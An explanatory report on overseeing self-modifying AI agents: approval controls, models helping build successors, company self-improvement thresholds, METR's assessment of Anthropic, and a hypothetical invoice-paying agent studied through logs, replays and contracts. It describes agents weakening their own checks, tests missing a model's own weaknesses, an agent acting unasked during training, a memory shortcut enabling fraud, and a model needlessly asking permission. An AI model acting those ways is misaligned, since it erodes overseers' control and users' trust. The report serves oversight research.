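Code has the strongest default protection, because software teams already had a review process. GitHub requires another reviewer to approve a pull request from its Copilot agent before anyone can merge it. Automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets, also need a person's approval by default. But GitHub has made both controls easier to relax. In March, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced that administrators could let the workflows run without approval, because waiting slowed work. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced an option, off by default, to let an AI reviewer approve pull requests.

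An AI reviewer does not tire after many requests, so it may be better than a person who has started approving them without reading. But a team that uses one to approve an agent's changes to its own harness would need to know how often the reviewer misses a harmful change, and whether it misses the same ones that the agent missed when writing them.

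## When agents help to build their successors

An agent can modify itself while in use, and developers also use agents to help build the next version by writing code, running experiments and tuning servers. People still approve the release, but the outgoing version has done more of the development work. Faults can then pass from one version to the next. For example, if the outgoing model writes a test that misses one of its own weaknesses, its successor can have the same weakness and still pass.

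### GPT-5.6 Sol and the software that runs it

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that engineers had used GPT-5.6 Sol, working inside Codex, to rewrite the kernels that carry out the model's own calculations. OpenAI said that this and Sol's other kernel improvements together reduced the cost of serving the model by 20%.

Sol also improved its draft model, a smaller model that predicts the next few tokens so that the main model can check them all at once. Each correct prediction saves the main model a step. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure. It then started the training and intervened without being asked when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The new draft model made token generation over 15% more efficient.

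Kernels suit this kind of work because engineers can time a new one and compare its output with the old one's. OpenAI also built software to help check the kernels Sol wrote. It is harder to check whether a model has chosen the right experiments. The figures come from OpenAI, which was advertising its efficiency and did not estimate what its engineers would have achieved without Sol.

Twenty days earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The two accounts are compatible, since making a model cheaper to serve does not make it more capable. But they show how much of its own engineering a model can do while still below a company's threshold.

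### What the thresholds trigger

The thresholds are meant to warn of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds in the table come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Anthropic's threshold comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as paraphrased in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

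| Threshold | Definition | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
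| Anthropic | Progress is, or Anthropic expects it to be, twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review, with no automatic pause |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security against criminal groups and insiders |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Security against most attacks by leading state hackers |

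Most of these safeguards protect a model from theft, since a thief could use it to speed up research elsewhere. They do not stop the company from using its own model to build a successor. Google DeepMind goes somewhat further by reviewing the safety of large-scale internal use when a model reaches its research thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level is the only one in the table that stops development.

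Anthropic used to have a similar rule. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's original commitment to pause if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it had replaced the automatic trigger with more flexible responses, partly because an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

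Some of Anthropic's restrictions apply to customers. Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that since September, Claude Opus 5.5 has passed a narrow set of requests about developing frontier language models to the weaker Opus 5, with a notice to the user. This slows outsiders who want to use Claude to build a rival, but it does not affect research inside Anthropic.

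### Two declarations in November

Anthropic warned investors on November 2, 2026 that it might soon meet its threshold. It also admitted that it had failed to notice large accelerations in the past, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). The company did not intend to let Claude design frontier models on its own without meaningful human oversight, and was considering a policy change to keep people in charge.

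On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met. According to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based the decision on its general pace of improvement and the models it expected to build, not on the abilities of existing models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research.

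OpenAI followed on November 17 with GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model at the High level for self-improvement. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI’s Latest Model Release*, reported that OpenAI compared this level to giving its researchers a "highly capable" assistant. Early reviewers were less impressed, and one complained that the model kept asking permission for harmless steps such as downloading a file. OpenAI replied that the model had changed a lot in the three or four days before release, so some reviewers may have judged a version that no customer received.

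A threshold based on expectations lets a company act before the risk arrives. It is also harder for others to check, because the evidence includes forecasts about models that do not exist yet.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, tested how much an outsider can learn about AI development inside a company. METR is a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent over 11 weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw training data that companies normally keep secret, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR accepted free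 use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a gradable result, so the finding may not extend to open-ended work. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

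The published part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A threshold of two falls inside both ranges, so the benchmark data alone cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The acceleration would also look larger than it is if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025.

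METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. The acceleration would then meet a threshold of twice the old rate only if the threshold counts all causes, not just AI.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

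Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply all the extra progress. Where *s* is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, they must now improve

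(1 + *s*) / *s*

times as fast as before. The result is 3 if *s* is one-half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra then widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes it matters as much as their labour, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Making discovery two to three times faster would then take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times. In an informal Slack poll, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

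The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Kwa, another METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that a large increase in the amount of code need not speed up research by the same factor. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI cannot help with the other half, even instant coding would only double their speed. So either AI also helps with the rest of their work, or the true gain is less than tenfold.

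### Whether outsiders can check the finding

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

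In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, it considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated that one of the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

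In May, METR (2026) had also judged that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them.

An evaluator with inside access can therefore catch a misleading statement, but the public cannot repeat the check. Public models are a poor substitute for the private data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but the unreleased models make that harder to believe.

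Inside access also depends on the company's goodwill. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

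Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence. If Congress kept the details confidential, this would answer the part of Anthropic's objection that concerns rivals reading them.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security of its weights, according to the explanation reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial"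 in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 people from pretraining to safety and security work, and introduced a trial 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help develop a more capable one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If a company finished a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of this work for about a sixth of that time, and a 60-day wait for two-thirds. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so either rule would slow the cycle without stopping it.

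Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Wright describes sceptics who suspect Anthropic of presenting commercial ambition as concern for safety. Their suspicion is hard to test because outsiders cannot see when pretraining would otherwise have started or whether the model was ready.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but considers the slowdown far too short. Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible and then an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Their disagreement depends largely on how long the safety research will take, which a six-week delay will not settle.

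### Company thresholds and outside approval

The best argument for letting companies set and apply their own thresholds is that they know most about their models and can act quickly. METR's inquiry took 11 weeks, and if METR's estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 22 weeks. A regulator that had to approve each step might be judging a model that researchers had already replaced. The regulator could also misjudge the evidence, as Anthropic believes the government did when it cut off Fable 5 in June.

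A company can also act on a private forecast before it has evidence that would satisfy a regulator. Anthropic did this twice in November, when it declared that it had met its threshold and when it delayed its training run.

The first argument for outside approval is that a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, which was part of Anthropic's reason for dropping its automatic pause. A rule that binds every company removes much of that disadvantage. Many people in the industry seem to want such a rule. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development. Amodei was among those who signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

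Outside approval also prevents a company from rewriting a threshold as the company approaches it. Anthropic's record in 2026 gives grounds for this worry. It weakened its commitment in February, and in August it described its progress more cautiously in public than in private, though it had invited the evaluators who exposed that difference.

Approval before public release would come too late for this risk, because a model can help build its successor as soon as the company's staff can use it. An outside body would have to approve that internal use or the next training run, and no government yet does either. That body would also need staff who can interpret the evidence, and even METR's team could not fully agree on what it meant.

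Amodei's proposals combine the two approaches. Companies would assess their own risks, evaluators with employee-like access would check the assessments, and the law would require a waiting period before a new model could work on the next one. The waiting period would be much easier to check than a threshold based on the speed of research. An inspector would need to establish only when a model finished training and when staff first used it to develop another, rather than whether progress had doubled.

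## Records and responsibility for changes

Explaining what a deployed agent did on a particular day requires many more records than checking a waiting period, which an inspector can do with two dates. These records often come from several companies.

In a hypothetical case, a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A software company provides the agent and runs it on another company's model. On March 2, the software company upgrades the model. On March 9, the furniture maker's head of accounts edits the prompt so that the agent no longer waits for a phone check on invoices below $20,000. On March 12, the agent saves a rule in its memory that it can accept new bank details by email from Norwell, a timber supplier. On March 16, a clerk forwards an invoice from a fraudster posing as Norwell, and the agent pays $18,400 into the wrong account.

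### The record for one day

| Item | Entry for March 16 | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | New version since March 2, with the name of the old one | Model developer and software company |
| Prompt | Full text, including the edit of March 9 | Furniture maker |
| Tools and skills | Version of each, unchanged since January | Software company |
| Memory | All notes, with the date and origin of each | Software company |
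| Permissions | Payments below $20,000 without a phone check | Furniture maker |
| Test evidence | New model tested on 500 old invoices, none with changed bank details | Software company |
| Approver | A product manager for the model, the head of accounts for the prompt, nobody for the shortcut | Both companies |
| Release and exposure | 5% of customers from February 24, all from March 2 | Software company |

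The investigator also needs to know which notes the agent loaded for this invoice, since it may have stored thousands. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose recording eight things about every action: the action the model proposed, the rules that software checked, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the versions of its code and skills, and any other agent that requested the action. They leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it can contain private information, and some developers' contracts may forbid logging it. Their list does not cover test results or the stages of a release, so a team needs a separate record of those.

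From December 2027, the AI Act will require some high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk, so its owner would keep such logs only by choice or under a contract.

### Altered and missing entries

A tamper-evident log makes later alterations detectable. For each entry, software computes a hash, a short value that changes if the entry changes, and stores it in the next entry. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the stored one. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so an outsider should regularly receive the latest one.

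Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a fingerprint of each batch of entries on a public blockchain, where nobody can change it unnoticed. In tests on artificial workloads, their system detected every alteration, deletion and reordering. It added a median of 48 microseconds per action, and publishing the fingerprints cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions. Companies that already trust the same auditor can give it the fingerprints instead.

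These methods cannot detect an action that the software never logged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore compares records from different sources. In Zhao's invented example, a firm says that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email, and the mail gateway's record shows that it was sent. The firm's policy also requires a record of approval on the server that issues approvals, but the server has none for this email, so the firm's claim is false. For the furniture maker, the bank's statement can reveal a payment missing from the agent's log.

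Zhao also recommends setting the terms of a claim before anyone reads the records: the policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records needed and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. An auditor can check whether an agent made any payment above $5,000 in March without an approval, but can't audit a claim that the agent "is safe".

### Lists of components and powers

Software companies use a bill of materials, a list of a program's components, to find products that contain a faulty part. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) extends the list to what an agent may do. The format covers the agent's model, tools, permissions, type of memory, credentials, approval steps and logs. It also includes a fingerprint of the prompt, so a reviewer can see that the prompt has changed without reading it.

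Dutta and Moharir wrote lists for 13 open-source agents, then made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software identified all 33, as expected, because every change altered a field that it compares. Judging by the lists, investigators would often lack evidence after an incident. On a 100-point scale for logging and related safeguards, coding agents averaged 34.6 and agents that search documents averaged 21.0.

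Such a list depends on accurate declarations. Comparing the furniture maker's lists for March 1 and March 16 would show the new model, the edited prompt and the missing phone check. It would not show the shortcut, because the lists describe the type of memory and not the individual notes.

### Finding the cause of the false payment

All three changes were in place when the agent paid, but an investigator cannot tell from the log which of them led to the payment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a record of a failure cannot distinguish its cause from something that merely coincided with it. The investigator can instead replay the task with a simulated bank, restoring one element at a time. The table gives invented results for 100 replays of each combination.

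| Model | Prompt | Shortcut | False payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | Kept | 60 |
| Old | New | Kept | 40 |
| New | Old | Kept | 4 |
| New | New | Deleted | 8 |
| Old | Old | Kept | 3 |
| Old | New | Deleted | 4 |
| New | Old | Deleted | 2 |
| Old | Old | Deleted | 2 |

Restoring the old prompt prevents 56 of the 60 false payments, deleting the shortcut prevents 52, and restoring the old model prevents 20. These figures add up to 128, but the three changes together caused only 58 extra false payments. The sum counts some payments more than once, because most of the extra payments occur only when the prompt edit and the shortcut are both present. Introducing each change on its own understates their effect, since no single change adds more than two false payments.

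In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) handles such interactions with Shapley values, which average a cause's effect over every order in which the causes could occur. Shah tested the method on the steps of simulated runs with known causes, but the arithmetic also works for changes to an agent. Here, it assigns 26.5 of the extra payments to the prompt edit, 24 to the shortcut and 7.5 to the model. An exact calculation needs a result for every combination of changes, or 1,024 results for ten changes. Shah limits the work by sampling.

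With 100 replays of each version, random variation gives the model's 20-point effect a margin of error of about 14 points. With 20 replays of each, the margin would be about 30 points, so the upgrade might have made no difference. A single replay in which the agent refuses the invoice is weak evidence, because the unchanged agent refuses it 40% of the time.

The replays also start too late to explain why the shortcut existed. The agent may have saved it because the edited prompt told it to avoid delays. To find out, the investigator would have to start from a copy saved before March 12 and count how often the agent writes the shortcut under each prompt. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of methods for diagnosing agents' failures, similarly notes that a change can fix a run without correcting the earliest cause.

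A saved copy may also leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Nine of the restored runs differed from the original when the failure rate was 5%, and 20 differed when it was 20%. The copies had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and all 24 runs matched the original once it was included. Even before this fix, runs restored from the same state had matched one another, so comparing only those runs would not have revealed the problem. With a hosted model, an exact replay may be impossible, particularly if the developer has retired the old version.

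### Who should answer for the payment

| Party | Could foresee | Could prevent | Could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That a new version might behave differently, but not this payment | By announcing the change and any known weaknesses | By keeping the old version available |
| Software company | That a false note could misdirect a payment | By checking bank details against an approved list | By restoring the old model and deleting the shortcut |
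| Furniture maker | That fraudsters imitate suppliers | By keeping the phone check | By restoring the prompt and asking the bank to recall the money |
| Clerk | The fraud, if the invoice looked suspicious | By questioning the invoice | By reporting the mistake quickly |

On these facts, the furniture maker and the software company should share most of the loss. The furniture maker removed a check meant to stop this kind of fraud. The software company let the agent decide which bank details to trust without review, and never tested the upgrade on invoices with changed details. The model developer would deserve more blame if it knew the new version was easier to deceive and did not disclose it.

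The Shapley values help find the cause, but they do not measure fault, because a sensible upgrade could contribute more to a loss than a careless edit.

### Does self-modification leave nobody responsible?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because their makers cannot fully control or predict the machines' behavior. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents. *Agents of Chaos*, which experimented with OpenClaw agents, concluded that responsibility could not be clearly assigned or enforced under current designs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers an extreme case in which AI systems write, review and test software with no person making the decisions.

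The argument leaves out the decision to let an agent modify itself. The software company could not have predicted the note about Norwell, but it could have predicted that an agent learning from emails would sometimes learn something false. It still let the agent's notes affect payments, so it can be responsible for that choice.

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) distinguishes responsibility gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Even if nobody deserves moral blame for the shortcut, a company can still have a duty to explain it, pay for the damage and prevent a repeat. The Product Liability Directive already makes companies pay for some harms regardless of blame, though it would not cover the furniture maker's loss.

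Matthias's argument is stronger when nobody can identify who made the decision, as when an anonymous person runs a free agent or several owners' agents influence one another. Records also help less when an agent changes its own weights. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that there is no agreed way to audit any change an agent makes to itself afterwards.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold accountable either the AI or an associated party, such as its owner. Holding the agent liable would help the furniture maker only if the agent had money or insurance, which a person or company would have to provide.

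### How contracts divide the loss

By default, the furniture maker would probably bear the loss. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, warns that suppliers often provide agents "as is" and disclaim responsibility for errors such as a wrong payment. Many contracts also exclude liability for lost profits and data, and cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid. If the furniture maker paid $500 a month and the cap was one year's fees, it could recover at most $6,000, about a third of its loss.

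Lawyers have proposed several terms to change this:

- **Notice of changes.** Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* suggests that suppliers tell customers about material changes to the model or its data. The furniture maker could then have tested the new model before March 2.
- **Audit logs.** Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) recommends a right to inspect readable records of the agent's decisions. The Australian firm Lander & Rogers prefers continuous access. Without the supplier's records, the furniture maker could not run the replays.
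- **Duties to step in.** Under Morgan Lewis' terms, the supplier may have to pause or retrain an agent whose behaviour drifts, and the customer may suspend it at once.
- **Indemnities.** An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Mayer Brown suggests one for outsiders' claims when an agent exceeds its authority, with exceptions for the customer's own misconfiguration, faulty data or approval of the action.

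The suggested indemnity would not help the furniture maker, because it covers outsiders' claims and this loss is the furniture maker's own. The software company could also call the prompt edit a misconfiguration. A performance target might not help either. Mayer Brown's example, a target of processing 99% of invoices correctly, would allow ten errors of any size in 1,000 invoices.

A higher liability cap would be more useful. The National Law Review describes "supercaps", which multiply the usual limit for particular harms. But Clifford Chance warns that buyers of standard products may not be able to negotiate. None of these firms reports how many contracts contain such terms.

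### What companies publish about changes

The furniture maker could learn little about the upgrade from public sources. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied nine companies that sell access to their models. Eight published release notes, but only two clearly marked changes relevant to safety. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests. Outsiders can still learn a good deal from release notes. DeepSeek's, for example, show that the model behind one unchanged name, deepseek-chat, went through ten releases in 19 months.

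Six of the nine companies published system cards or similar reports that compared safety between versions. Some of these reports also correct errors in earlier ones, as xAI's card for Grok 4.1 did. Companies disclose less about their chatbots. None of the seven that ran both a chatbot and an API revealed which dated version of the model the chatbot used. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompt, but a system prompt is only one part of an agent's configuration.

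*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agent products as of December 31, 2025. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries. Only four agents had their own system cards, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. The index did not count release notes. It relied on public documents, so a blank entry may mean that a company ran tests and kept the results private.

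AI companies also change their safety policies without fully disclosing what changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that the developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. Counting vague mentions as disclosure lowers the figure to 30%. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. A Claude model first classified the changes and Zhu reviewed about a third of the results, so the exact figures depend partly on their judgement. Anthropic avoids much of the problem by publishing marked-up versions of its policy.

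Incident reports, such as OpenAI's on sycophancy and Anthropic's on Claude Code, give more detail about what went wrong, but companies choose which incidents to explain. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gathers 487 public disclosures about agents and removes duplicates. It cannot show how often agents fail, because it doesn't count undisclosed incidents or successful tasks.

### Who can investigate

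| | Internal review | Outside audit | Public investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The company's own records | Whatever the company or contract allows | Whatever the law lets officials demand |
| Who pays | The company | Usually the company or its customer | Mostly taxpayers |
| Power to compel a repair | Managers can order one | None, unless a contract provides it | Regulators or courts may order one |

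An internal review is the fastest way to stop further false payments, but the software company has an interest in blaming the prompt edit. An outside auditor can be more impartial but may lose access or be unable to publish the evidence, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. Companies can also restrict unofficial testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine companies either banned benchmarking or restricted competitive uses in ways that could discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for testing in the public interest.

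A public investigation would be excessive for a single payment of $18,400. It would make sense if many businesses reported similar payments after the same model upgrade, because officials could combine records that no one customer can see. The officials would need technical staff and legal authority over the companies involved.

### Security, privacy and trade secrets

A complete record of the invoice agent would contain bank details, suppliers' prices and employees' names. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry separately, so the company can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. The protection is weaker if a court orders the company to hand over the key used to derive all the keys for a batch.

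Privacy law may require a company to delete personal data. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) erases the contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints and the decisions they record. An auditor can still check that nobody altered the log, but can no longer read the erased contents, such as an invoice. The company therefore has to keep the contents long enough for customers to discover a fault.

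Publishing every prompt and permission would help attackers as well as auditors, and could reveal a company's methods to competitors. Disclosure can instead depend on what each group needs. The public could receive the date of each change, the part affected and any known risks. Deployers would also need test results and a list of the agent's powers, while auditors and regulators could see the full records in confidence.

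Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies disclose, within a fixed period, any change to a prompt, tool, safeguard or similar component. This could produce hundreds of notices a year for coding agents with several releases a week. A separate list of changes to permissions, approval steps and safeguards would make the most important ones easier to find.
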